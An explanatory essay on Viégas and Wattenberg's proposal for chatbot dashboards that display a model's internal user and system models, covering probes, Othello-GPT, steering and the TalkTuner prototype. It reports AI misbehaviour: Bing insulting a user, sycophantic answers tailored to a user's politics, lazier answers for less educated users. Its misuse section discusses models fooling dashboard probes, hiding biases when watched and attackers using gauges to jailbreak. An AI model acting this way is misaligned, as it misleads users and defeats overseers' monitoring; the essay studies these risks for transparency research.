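# "The System Model and the User Model": Viégas and Wattenberg's case for chatbot dashboards

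## What the essay argues and why

*The System Model and the User Model* (2023) is a speculative essay on interface design by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, two computer scientists at Harvard University. They propose that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars and ovens do. A dashboard would sit beside the chat and show real-time information about the internal state of the neural network producing the replies. Viégas and Wattenberg have worked together for about two decades on data visualization and, more recently, on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

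A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Viégas called this "fancy autocomplete" in a talk covered by Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). To make its prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who has the network can record them, but they are unlabeled. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent, and a standard tool for this is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. To build one for a user's age group, a researcher collects conversations with people of known age, records the network's activations as it processes each one, fits the classifier on some of the conversations and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about age, but not that the network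 uses it.

### Two conversations

In 2023, Viégas was trying out ChatGPT in Portuguese, her native language. According to Weaver's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), she asked what to wear to a fancy work event, and ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to addressing her as a woman. Viégas told Wattenberg, and they wondered, "does it have an internal model of gender?" She would probably never have noticed the switch in English, because English adjectives, unlike many Portuguese ones, don't change with the gender of the person they describe.

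The other conversation took place in February 2023, when another user asked the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine where to see the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened two months before. Fortune (2023) described a screenshot in which the chatbot correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023, but then said that this was before December 16, 2022. In The Verge's report, which the AI Incident Database preserves, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and told the user to apologize or shut up. It wrote, "You have not been a good user," and a little later, "I have been a good Bing." Such stories reached the press as screenshots from strangers, but The Verge's own staff had recorded similar exchanges and thought many of the reports were true.

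The user had no way to check whether the network contained a running score for the person and another for the chatbot, as those two sentences seem to suggest.

### From speedometers to chatbots

Viégas and Wattenberg start from a conjecture, the world model hypothesis, that researchers can tie important parts of a network's behaviour to interpretable models it contains of the world it deals with. If that is right, someone could read those models and display them on a screen in simplified form. A speedometer does something like this for a car. It leaves out nearly everything about the engine, and drivers can use it without understanding mechanics.

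A closer comparison is the screen in a Tesla, which shows the traffic around the car as the car's software registers it. A driver who sees a truck through the windshield but not on the screen learns that the software has missed it. Tesla's engineers designed the software to track such things, so they know where to find that information. But nobody wrote a "user" or "truth" component into ChatGPT. If a language model has anything of the kind, it developed during training, and researchers have to find it. The proposal therefore depends on interpretability research as much as on design.

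Viégas and Wattenberg intend the dashboard for ordinary users. Interpretability tools have mostly served the people who build and study networks, who are absent when a conversation goes wrong. In the Portuguese exchange, only Viégas knew that the chatbot's guess about her was wrong, so she was the one person who could have corrected it had she been shown it. Arguing for gauges, she later told an audience that the earliest steam locomotives had controls for going and stopping but nothing to measure water consumption, and that some of them exploded. Safety improved, she said, once railways had dynamometer cars, which were carriages full of measuring equipment. This example supports instruments in general better than it supports instruments for everybody, since engineers read the dials in a dynamometer car and passengers did not. The speedometer is a better precedent because it serves an amateur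 who controls the machine, which is roughly a chatbot user's position.

Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that two of a network's internal models, the system model and the user model, will matter nearly everywhere. A network that has processed a large part of the internet might model almost anything, and a specialized product might need gauges of its own.

The User Model is the network's internal representation of the person it is talking with. It may include facts, such as the person's age and country, and things closer to judgements, such as Bing's "good user". Good advice often depends on those facts, and a chatbot that has them wrong can give bad advice with no sign of the error in its prose. The User Model also bears on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they would like to hear. Harvard Magazine describes a test in which researchers asked a chatbot whether it preferred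 a smaller or a bigger government. It chose smaller after they introduced themselves as a conservative man and bigger after they introduced themselves as a liberal woman. A user who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect it, but a dashboard light reading "conservative" next to the reply would have given them one.

The System Model is the network's internal representation of itself and of what it is doing. It includes whether the network is writing fiction or reporting facts, which its prose may not reveal because it is equally fluent in both, and whether the intent behind a reply is friendly or hostile to the user. Viégas has said that she wants a warning sign for when a chatbot has "flipped from fact to fiction". She and Wattenberg avoid the more obvious term "self-model" because it suggests consciousness, which they do not claim. A network can represent whether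 it is in the middle of a story without being conscious.

### Do networks contain such models?

Many people doubted that language models have internal models of the world. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data. They denied that its text rests on any model of the world or "any model of the reader's state of mind", which comes close to denying the User Model two years before Viégas and Wattenberg named it. They reasoned that training data contains only the form of language, never the sharing of thoughts with a listener, and that readers supply the coherence themselves because they can't help looking for a mind behind words.

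The Portuguese episode doesn't show whether the chatbot had a User Model. Perhaps texts about suits and work events address men more often than women, so masculine endings were more likely until the word "dress" made feminine ones more likely. This explanation doesn't require the chatbot to form any internal representation of Viégas. If it does form one, a researcher should be able to find that representation in the activations and change it, and the output should change to match.

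In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on the board game Othello. Viégas and Wattenberg were both on the team, and the study was the clearest evidence they had for their hypothesis. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter many squares and the legal moves depend on the state of the board. The team trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal play, written out as lists of squares. The network was not given the rules or the layout of the board, not even the fact that C4 is next to B4.

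The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this accuracy. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed every game with a particular opening from the training data, which excluded a quarter of all possible games.

The researchers then trained probes to identify, from the activations, whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. The team next adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one chosen square, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment.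 In another 1,000 cases, the team used boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A system that only stitched together sequences it had observed should not be able to predict legal moves on those boards so accurately.

One detail of the result changed within a year. The successful probes were small neural networks themselves; linear probes, the simplest kind, had failed on at least a fifth of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well after all if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black and white. The network represents the board from the point of view of whoever is about to move, so the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Editing the board also became simple. If **h** is the list of activations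 and **w** is the probe's direction for, say, "this square is mine", the researcher replaces **h** with

**h** + α **w** / ‖**w**‖

where α sets the strength of the push. This is steering: changing a network's output by adding a chosen vector to its activations. With linear probes and edits of this kind, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, read the board with 99% accuracy and changed the predicted moves with almost no errors. For anyone planning a dashboard there is a warning in this, since the first team had looked for the categories a spectator would use and the network was using different ones.

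The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and compared their internal representations directly, because they worried that probes can pick up spurious correlations. The models had learned very similar features of the board.

How far the network relies on its board is less clear. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, a stricter measure than checking its top choice. The total stays low but grows during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. They also cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games, which can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. A network that relied only on an accurate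 internal board wouldn't do that. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, concede that Othello-GPT uses a variety of brittle heuristics as well as a world model.

Othello is also an easier case than people, because its world has only 64 squares and a short program can compute the true state of each one. The "sentiment neuron" is closer to the User Model because it represents something about a person writing in natural language, though only one thing. Alec Radford and colleagues found it in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activation of this single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed it at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, the network wrote unfavourable text.

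None of this shows that a network understands anything. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the Othello experiments found a board representation with a demonstrated role in prediction, but concludes that calling it a "world model" does nothing to show understanding. A dashboard needs only for the displayed quantity to be present in the network and to affect the replies. Evidence for the effect on replies tends to be limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that researchers may be able to decode information that the network never uses.

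In their 2025 paper Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turned these requirements into a definition, which applies to a chatbot's user without much strain. Let *w* be the person at the keyboard and α(*w*) the text that person types. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the text into activations, and a probe *g* turns the activations into a simple description such as an age group. The activations contain a world model if, to a good approximation,

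*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

where φ(*w*) is the description a human would give and *g* is a simple function, usually a linear one. That alone is too easy to satisfy, so they add conditions. An equally simple function should not be able to get the description straight from the text, or from the output. And for the model to count as causal, it must predict some aspect of what the network produces, which researchers can test by intervening on it. Once Viégas had typed "dress", a probe reading "female" would have proved little, because the word gives it away. Her opening question is the better test. To tell such cases apart, researchers need a wording baseline, a measure of how well the words of a conversation predict the property without any help from the activations.

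Viégas and Wattenberg think a dashboard could be worth having even if the full hypothesis fails and networks turn out to have only partial models of the world, mixed with cruder statistics. The 2025 paper also leans toward partial models. Its authors doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, and they speculate that "local" models, which hold only in some contexts, are the most one can hope for in a general-purpose system. This fallback is reasonable, but a gauge that reads a local model would be less dependable than a speedometer, which works on every road. The gauge could be right about tax questions and meaningless in a conversation about poetry, and the user could not tell from looking at it when it was reliable.

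### Whether conversation is enough

Why add a dashboard to a chatbot when users can already ask it what it assumes about them? Conversation is an extremely flexible way for a chatbot to give people information.

Viégas and Wattenberg reply with an analogy to face-to-face conversation, in which people also watch each other's body language and notice when it doesn't fit what the other person is saying. Text chat has no such second channel, and a dashboard would supply one. They want it to run alongside the conversation, not replace it. The analogy explains why a second channel could be valuable, but it can't show that this one would be reliable, since people have a lifetime of practice at reading faces and none at reading activations.

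Their other reply carries more weight. A system may hold information that it "cannot or will not express". It may be unable to because nothing in its training taught it to turn its activations into accurate statements about them, and it may be unwilling because training has made some statements unlikely, such as telling a customer that it has them down as poor. The Portuguese exchange fits this well. ChatGPT's reply never stated that it took Viégas for a man. The assumption came out through grammar, and in a language without gendered adjectives it could have shaped the advice just the same and left no trace. (TalkTuner, the prototype that their lab went on to build, puts such assumptions on screen.)

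The Bing conversation is weaker support for a dashboard, because a gauge showing "hostile" beside the words "You have not been a good user" would have told the user nothing new. The gauge would have helped only if it had shown hostility some messages earlier, while the replies were still polite. Nobody has the activations from that conversation, so we don't know whether it would have.

Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledged that much of this was conjecture. When they published the essay in May 2023, they had run no user studies and had no specific evidence that any large language model contained either a User Model or a System Model. They called the question of which internal states would help users, and in what circumstances, "wide open".

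## Choosing what to show and how to show it

A network with billions of parameters probably represents far more about a conversation than fits on a screen. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg expect the choice of features to be the most important decision in designing a dashboard. They think only extensive experimentation can identify the right ones. For the User Model, they suggest borrowing an old rule about what to ask before speaking: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?"

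Gender is one of Viégas and Wattenberg's hard cases. The network's estimate of a user's gender matters when the user asks what to wear, but automated gender inference causes many problems, so a reading can be useful and still undesirable to display. Another hard case is a programmer's skill, which a coding assistant may well estimate accurately. Seeing that estimate could reassure some programmers and insult others.

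The rule suits speakers better than gauges, because a "true" gauge could mean either that the network's model of the user is correct or that the gauge accurately shows the network's state. Only the second meaning makes sense, since under the first a designer would have hidden ChatGPT's mistaken guess that Viégas was a man, and a dashboard is meant to reveal such mistakes.

Necessity and kindness can also conflict. In their public lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) mention research at the AI company Anthropic in which language models gave lazier answers to users who seemed less educated. A gauge reading "low education" is very unkind, but the person it describes needs it most. Leaving it out would spare that person's feelings without improving the answers they get. The essay doesn't rank the three questions, but necessity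 probably has to come before kindness.

Viégas was more specific in her 2023 lecture, which is available as a machine transcript on Coconote. She wanted gauges for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and for the chatbot's helpfulness and truthfulness. She also expected dashboards to vary by purpose. A coding assistant, for example, could show which programming language and style it is using.

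Viégas and Wattenberg think states that bear on safety should be especially prominent. They would treat a feature for whether the network is judging the user negatively, if researchers found one, like a car's low-fuel light or the speed-limit mark on a speedometer. But a fuel light comes on at a known level, and the driver knows what to do about it. Nobody knows how negative a judgement has to be before the replies suffer, and the user's best response is probably just to start a new conversation.

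### Fixed gauges or sudden changes

Some older products already let users see part of how the system models them. Google's "Why This Ad" feature roughly explains why a person is seeing an ad, and the music service Pandora can describe the features of songs it predicts a listener will like. People generally have to ask for these explanations. A dashboard would be on screen throughout the conversation, so its designer has to decide how to use the space at each moment.

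The simplest design is a fixed set of gauges, which users can learn to find as drivers learn to find the speedometer. Viégas and Wattenberg expect that researchers will eventually be able to read far more than a fixed set could hold, and they suggest that the display could then depend on context. An aspect that is usually unimportant may be worth showing when it shifts suddenly. In the lecture, Viégas gave the example of a warning sign that would come on when a user who had just asked who the president is then asked for everything the chatbot knows about unicorns.

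Alerts of this kind would miss some of the errors that matter most. According to the transcript, ChatGPT addressed Viégas as a man in its first reply, when she had written only a greeting. An alert for sudden changes would have stayed off while ChatGPT recommended men's clothes, and come on when she mentioned the dress, just as the network got her gender right. It could also miss slow changes if no single step were large enough to set it off. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, addressed this in their MIT display by plotting traits over the whole conversation. They showed only six traits to avoid overwhelming people. A few permanent gauges, with alerts for everything else, seem better than either alone.

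### Gauges instead of faces

Viégas and Wattenberg drew a mock-up of a chat window with a panel on the left that displays aspects of both the System Model and the User Model. The user can choose which ones to see. The conversation is adapted from real ChatGPT output, but the dashboard is speculative. When the chatbot switches from factual information to a more fictional reply, an orange highlight in the panel marks the rapid change. Some of the features, including the user's gender, are deliberately provocative because Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to start a discussion about what a dashboard should show. TalkTuner, which Chen, Wu, DePodesta and colleagues built for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), also has a panel on the left, but it shows only the User Model.

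Letting users choose what to see partly addresses the kindness problem, since a programmer who doesn't want to see an estimate of her skill can hide it. It helps less with necessity, because people can't choose well until they know which of the network's assumptions affect the answers they get. Users also have to interpret the orange highlight, because the panel can show a switch to fiction, but only the user knows whether she wanted fiction. The switch is fine if she asked for a bedtime story and alarming if she asked about a drug dose.

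The mock-up is deliberately plain. If the key readings turn out to be yes-or-no values or single numbers, ordinary lights and dials can display them without any new design. Viégas and Wattenberg call this a "steampunk" approach, meaning old-fashioned instruments attached to the latest technology. Dials can also show things that no facial expression conveys, such as that a text is nonfiction. And a panel that looks like part of a machine reminds people that they are using one, which is easy to forget when it writes fluent sentences.

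They distrust cartoons for a related reason. Suppose a designer found variables in the System Model that work somewhat like emotions and displayed them as a cartoon face. Any drawing of a person or an animal would imply much more than those variables justify. A drawing of the user would be worse. If the network represents only that the user is a woman of about sixty, the artist still has to choose her hair, clothes and skin colour, and the user will reasonably suppose that the network guessed those too.

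This is a conjecture, and Viégas and Wattenberg concede that research on human-like interfaces has found both good and bad effects, with important differences between individuals. Their case for a second channel also drew on how much people learn from faces and body language, but a panel of dials doesn't use that skill.

Human comparisons are harder to avoid in words. Critics of chatbots that call themselves "I" worry about hype, disappointed expectations and people evading responsibility for what their machines do. But talking to a chatbot is so much like talking to a person that avoiding all such language would be cumbersome. Treating the network a little like a mind can even help. For example, adding "Let's think step by step" to a request can improve the answer. Viégas and Wattenberg leave open whether to use human terms, although the choice affects their own gauges. A dial labelled "helpfulness"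 describes the network in human terms even if the dial looks mechanical.

### Showing readings that flicker

Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a chatbot's internal models may be unstable, and that this makes displaying them more important. They return to the example of the Tesla screen. When the car stops at a light, the vehicles around it sometimes flicker on the display and jump back and forth between lanes. This is jarring, but it reminds the driver that the software models the road imperfectly. Similarly, if a network's representation of the user wavers between an adult and a child, the user should find out and clear up the confusion. Viégas told her audience that she would want this reading for her own children.

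The comparison works better for the User Model than for the System Model. A driver can look through the windshield and see that the other cars are standing still. Similarly, a user knows her own age, so if the age gauge jumps about, she can see that something is wrong and state her age. But she often doesn't know whether a reply is fact or fiction, which is why she needed a gauge for it. If that gauge flickers, she can't tell whether the network is unstable or the probe is poor. Even so, showing the flicker is more honest than smoothing the gauge until it looks reliable.

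A gauge can mislead even when its reading is steady. Viégas and Wattenberg presented TalkTuner at a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Weaver reports that participants criticized some probes for capturing stereotypes more than anything informative, and thought that a simplified display often makes a complicated system harder to understand.

### Getting the data out

Most developers who put a chatbot in a product don't run the network themselves. Their software sends the user's text to a provider such as OpenAI through an API and gets text back. The same reply can appear on a website, in a workplace messaging service such as Slack or as speech, and each of these would need a way to show the internal readings. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that providers return the readings along with the text and let developers decide how to present them, perhaps as a panel on a website or as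 physical lights on a voice device. The provider could send the readings in a separate stream or as markup inside the reply.

Building a dashboard for a closed model requires the provider's cooperation. Viégas and Wattenberg could only guess that ChatGPT had a gender feature, and in a footnote they leave checking this as "an exercise for the reader at OpenAI". Karny and colleagues avoided this problem by running a model whose weights anyone can download.

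In 2023, an audience member asked why companies would offer a dashboard when it might be more profitable to hide how their chatbots judge people. Viégas said regulation might force them to show that they were acting responsibly, and pointed to a new White House executive order on AI. She said companies would also benefit from having dashboards themselves before releasing a product, because their engineers need to know how it works and how it fails. The second is a good reason to build a dashboard, but not to show it to customers.

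### Two worries about misuse

One of two objections Viégas and Wattenberg raise to their own proposal is that a dashboard could help users who deliberately try to make a chatbot produce something harmful. From the text alone, these users may learn little more than that an attempt failed, but a gauge could also show whether it had moved the network closer to a bad state. Viégas and Wattenberg accept that this may be so and want more research, but they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm. They compare the gauge to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast the car can go but is still worth having for safety.

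The speedometer analogy understates the problem. A driver can speed without a speedometer, but the attacker might need the dashboard to succeed. Viégas and Wattenberg had no data on how often that would happen. Providers could reduce the risk by showing coarser readings, though honest users would then get less information too.

The other objection is that an AI system might undermine the dashboard. If a system ever tried to harm people, a dashboard would give them an advantage, since they could see information about its internal state that the system itself might not have. The system could take away that advantage by learning to fool the software that extracts the readings, or by tricking a user into describing them. Viégas and Wattenberg say this needs more thought, and suggest a social norm against "telling a robot its own emotions".

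A norm like that addresses only the trickery, and everyone who uses chatbots would have to follow it. It does nothing about a network whose activations have come to produce false probe readings. Developers could cause this by accident if they trained a network until its "hostile" gauge read low, because the training might change only what the probe detects and leave the hostility in place. The readings can also leak back to the network without any conversation about emotions. If the provider embeds them in each reply as markup, as the essay allows, and the developer's software sends the whole conversation back with the next message, the network receives its own readings unless someone strips out the markup. This seems a good reason to prefer the separate stream.

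Weaver reports that participants at the 2025 workshop raised both worries again. Some feared that models might hide their biases once they detected scrutiny, and others feared that malicious actors might use dashboards to cause harm.

### The 2025 version

*Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), an edited version of the essay, was published on April 15, 2025 in *The Bridge*, a National Academy of Engineering quarterly that goes to about 7,000 people, including members of Congress, agency officials and engineering deans. It keeps the central proposal, the mock-up and the three-question rule. The passage on misuse is nearly word for word the same and adds no new reply to either worry.

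Viégas and Wattenberg write more confidently in 2025 than in 2023. They no longer call their argument "tentative and untested", and where they once "would speculate" that ChatGPT has a model of gender in every language, they now say it "appears to have" one. Their lab had built TalkTuner in the meantime, but on Meta's LLaMA, so that work could not establish the firmer claim about ChatGPT.

In a new section, Viégas and Wattenberg consider whether dashboards are technically feasible. They argue that a useful display needs only a few important dimensions, and that researchers have already found many that they can both read and use to control a network's output. They cite TalkTuner and displays from the startup Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce that let users control certain features of a chatbot. In place of the Othello experiments, their best evidence in 2023, they discuss newer techniques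 such as the sparse autoencoder, which may let researchers find many interpretable features automatically instead of training a probe for each.

The new version also moves from watching a chatbot to controlling it. Viégas and Wattenberg compare dashboards with the artificial horizon and the altimeter, which made aircraft safer and easier to control in the early twentieth century, and suggest that dashboards with adjustable settings could help protect children. They don't discuss who would control these settings. This matters for the first misuse worry, because a malicious user who can set the network's internal state has much more power than one who can only read it. Their reply to that worry still covers only reading.

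Lastly, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine measurements that prove useful across many dashboards becoming the basis for AI standards, much as speed limits rely on speedometers. They argue that society would struggle to agree on limits for internal states that nobody outside the companies has seen. However, speed limits depend on a mile per hour being the same in every car. Two companies' "hostility" gauges would use different probes on different networks, so a reading of 0.7 might not mean the same thing on both.

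The version in *The Bridge* omits the passages on plain gauges, anthropomorphism, imperfect models and programming interfaces, either to make room for this material or perhaps to suit a broader readership. Losing the passage on imperfect models is unfortunate. Legislators who read this version would have seen the suggestion that dashboard readings might one day have limits, like speed limits, but not the example of the flickering cars, which showed how unsteady such readings can be.

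## How TalkTuner reads and changes the User Model

In June 2024, thirteen months after the essay, Viégas and Wattenberg's group at Harvard published a working dashboard called TalkTuner. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) credit the essay and *Representation Engineering*, a related 2023 proposal by Andy Zou and colleagues. TalkTuner keeps the essay's User Model and the panel beside the chat. It adds a control that lets users change a reading they disagree with, which also changes the chatbot's answers. It leaves out the System Model, so the panel would not warn a user if the chatbot slipped from fact into fiction or, like Bing, turned hostile. The User Model was probably easier to build, because researchers can invent a user of known age but have no simple way to label a reply with the network's intent.

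### Reading four attributes

TalkTuner runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model Meta released in 2023 that is now several generations old. The dashboard covers the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, the four gauges Viégas asked for in her 2023 lecture.

Real conversations with users of known age or income are scarce, so the team generated 13,900 conversations by having two language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself, play users with a given attribute. The gender attribute has only two values. The team began with a non-binary category as well, but dropped it because, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Kind of User Are You?*, the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. TalkTuner therefore misreads the gender of non-binary users, regardless of how the network represents them.

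The next problem was where in the network to look. A network computes activations for every word of a conversation, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that inferences about the user don't sit at any fixed position in the text. TalkTuner gets around this by adding an unfinished sentence after the conversation: "I think the [attribute] of this user is". To predict the next word, the network has to bring together whatever it has on that attribute, and the probe reads the activations at that point. It computes

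p = σ(⟨X, θ⟩)

where X is the list of activations and θ is a list of weights learned in training. The brackets mean a weighted sum, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes that sum into a probability between 0 and 1. On conversations held back from training, these reading probes were right 94% of the time for gender and 98% for age, with the other two attributes in between.

The added sentence poses a question that the network wouldn't otherwise get. The probe may therefore be reading a prediction that the network makes only in response to that sentence and doesn't use when it answers a question about flights or clothes.

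### Changing an attribute

To steer the chatbot, the team trained a second set of probes, called control probes, on activations from the end of the user's message, just before the network begins its reply. If a user wants to be treated as a college graduate, the software adds a multiple of the probe's direction for that value to the activations, as in the Othello experiments. The activations **x** become **x** + N**v**, where **v** is the direction and N = 8. The network computes in 40 successive layers, and the software makes this change in layers 20 to 29.

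Chen and colleagues tested steering with the control probes on 30 questions per attribute, chosen because a good answer might depend on who is asking, and GPT-4 judged the results. Steering succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with 80% to 93% when the researchers used the reading probes' directions. Yet the control probes predict the attributes less accurately, so the direction that best predicts an attribute is evidently not the one that best changes how the chatbot treats the user. Because TalkTuner uses different directions for its display and its controls, a reading of "college" doesn't guarantee that the chatbot is treating the user as it would if she had set the control to "college".

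In their 2024 lecture, Viégas and Wattenberg showed how steering changed a chatbot's reply to a user who lives in Boston and asks for the best way to get to Hawaii on vacation. With socioeconomic status set to middle, the chatbot recommended flying and wrote that plenty of airlines offered "direct or connecting flights". With the status set to low, it wrote, "Unfortunately, there are no direct flights from Boston to Hawaii," and suggested layovers in cities such as Los Angeles. Some users might have welcomed a reply that only put cheaper options first, but these two replies can't both be true, so the chatbot gave false information about airline schedules in one of them.

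As the researchers gradually raised the socioeconomic setting, the prices of the items the chatbot recommended rose in steps.

### What the user sees

The panel shows a confidence percentage beside each attribute. The readings are "unknown" at the start of a conversation and update as the user writes. The user can also pin a value, and the software then steers the replies toward it.

Pinning makes it easy to compare answers. A user can ask the Hawaii question twice with different settings and see which parts of the answer depend on her supposed income. If she only wants to correct a mistake on the panel, she could type the correction instead, since *What Kind of User Are You?* found, over 120 requests, that steering had the same effect on the output as stating the attribute in the prompt.

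The percentages are easy to misread. *What gives you away*, a forum post, rebuilt these probes on another model and found that they gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a male user. Mentioning being a "dad of three" raised the figure to 0.996, while "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. Measured before σ converts scores to probabilities, the two phrases had equal and opposite effects of about 2.75 units. But on a panel, the mother would see 50% and reasonably conclude that the chatbot had no idea of her gender, even though her phrase had moved the score as far as the father's did. Showing how far the latest message moved a reading would help.

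### Would the words alone be enough?

Accuracies of 94% and above may not be strong evidence that LLaMa2Chat has a User Model. An actor told to play a twelve-year-old will talk a lot about homework and parents, so a program that only counts words could guess the age.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed this wording baseline in October 2026. Garg took the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released and trained simple classifiers on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with no language model involved. Garg compares the results with the published probe accuracies:

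| Attribute | Number of values | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 3 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the wording baseline's margin of error, and every control probe's accuracy is below the baseline's estimate. The baseline was nearly the same when it used only the user's messages, so the words that reveal the attributes are in the role-played users' messages, not the chatbot's replies. Some of those words are habits of the model that played the users. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 on the three attributes with conversations from both models.

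Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out a User Model, because the role-players wrote these conversations to reveal the attribute, which leaves a probe little room to beat the baseline. Othello-GPT did much better in the same check. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 0.99, against 0.81 for a baseline that uses who placed each disc but not which discs have since flipped.

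A fairer test would use text whose wording suggests an attribute the user may not have. Viégas and Wattenberg tried this with cars. They gave the network sentences of the form "I have a Kia car", with brands going up in price to Rolls-Royce, and compared the probe's readings with its reading for "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car". Both Rolls-Royce sentences name the same brand, but only the one beginning "I have" is evidence of the user's wealth. They concluded that the probe captures something about the user and not merely the user's words. This is better evidence than the accuracy scores, though it covers one attribute and one kind of sentence, and a word counter might produce some of the same results by detecting "I have".

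The researchers also tested their probes on Reddit comments by people who had reported their gender. Probes trained only on synthetic conversations were right 89.5% of the time, so they had learned more than the mannerisms of GPT-3.5. But nobody seems to have computed a wording baseline for those comments, and even if the probes clearly beat one, there would be two possible explanations. The network might represent the writer as a woman, or it might just represent the meanings of her words, which would let a probe recognize a feminine topic in phrases that weren't in its training data.

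### What steering adds

Steering provides evidence that a wording baseline can't explain, because the Hawaii question was worded the same both times and only the activations differed. Whatever the control probes' directions represent, shifting the activations along them changes the answers in ways that fit the label. So these directions affect behaviour, which is one of the things Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require of a causal world model.

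This leaves open whether the network uses the same directions when nobody is changing its activations. *What Kind of User Are You?* partly answers this. Across several open models, it finds evidence for a link from the user's attributes to the network's representation, and for another from that representation to the reply. But the evidence for the first link comes from probing synthetic conversations, where Garg's objection applies. A push of fixed size over ten layers may also take the activations further than any real conversation would. A stricter test would be to let a real user's cues build up naturally, erase the direction, and see whether the chatbot stops tailoring its answers to her.

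The meaning of the direction is also uncertain. A "low status" vector could represent the user as poor, or it could represent a theme, such as tight budgets and limited options, that makes certain sentences more likely regardless of who is asking. Rising prices fit both readings. GPT-4's verdicts can't distinguish between them, because GPT-4 can confirm that an answer suits a poor user but not why the network produced it. The distinction may not matter much to someone planning a trip, since she gets the worse answer either way, but it matters for the gauge because its label describes the user.

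### Asking instead of reading

A much simpler dashboard would prompt the chatbot for its assumptions about the user and display the answer. That would work even on closed models, without the provider's cooperation. Viégas and Wattenberg objected that a network may be unable to report its assumptions or may withhold them, and researchers have since tested this.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Transluce made the most direct comparison, in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They judge a reading of the network's user model by how the network behaves rather than by facts such as the user's real gender, which the network may have inferred incorrectly. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the reply names an office in Tokyo, the network has inferred that the user lives in Japan, which they call a revealed belief.

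TalkTuner's probes were trained on labels for each user's intended attributes, so they may detect faint signs of a user's gender that don't affect the chatbot's replies. This weakness could hide a mistake like the one ChatGPT made about Viégas.

Transluce's alternative is a decoder, a copy of the language model trained to take the original's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Transluce trained it on tens of thousands of synthetic examples covering 74 attributes, keeping only those where the network's behaviour matched the intended attribute. Because the decoder is a language model, it can answer questions about attributes outside its training, whereas TalkTuner needs a new probe for each new attribute.

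On PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who also filled in a survey, the decoder for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' real gender. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the decoder identified users' real gender 47% of the time, which is too inaccurate for a public dashboard but better than the 26% for asking an open question and 6% for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. However, two models are weak evidence of a trend, and a chatbot may avoid gender because it is a sensitive subject. For other attributes, they found that asking often works well.

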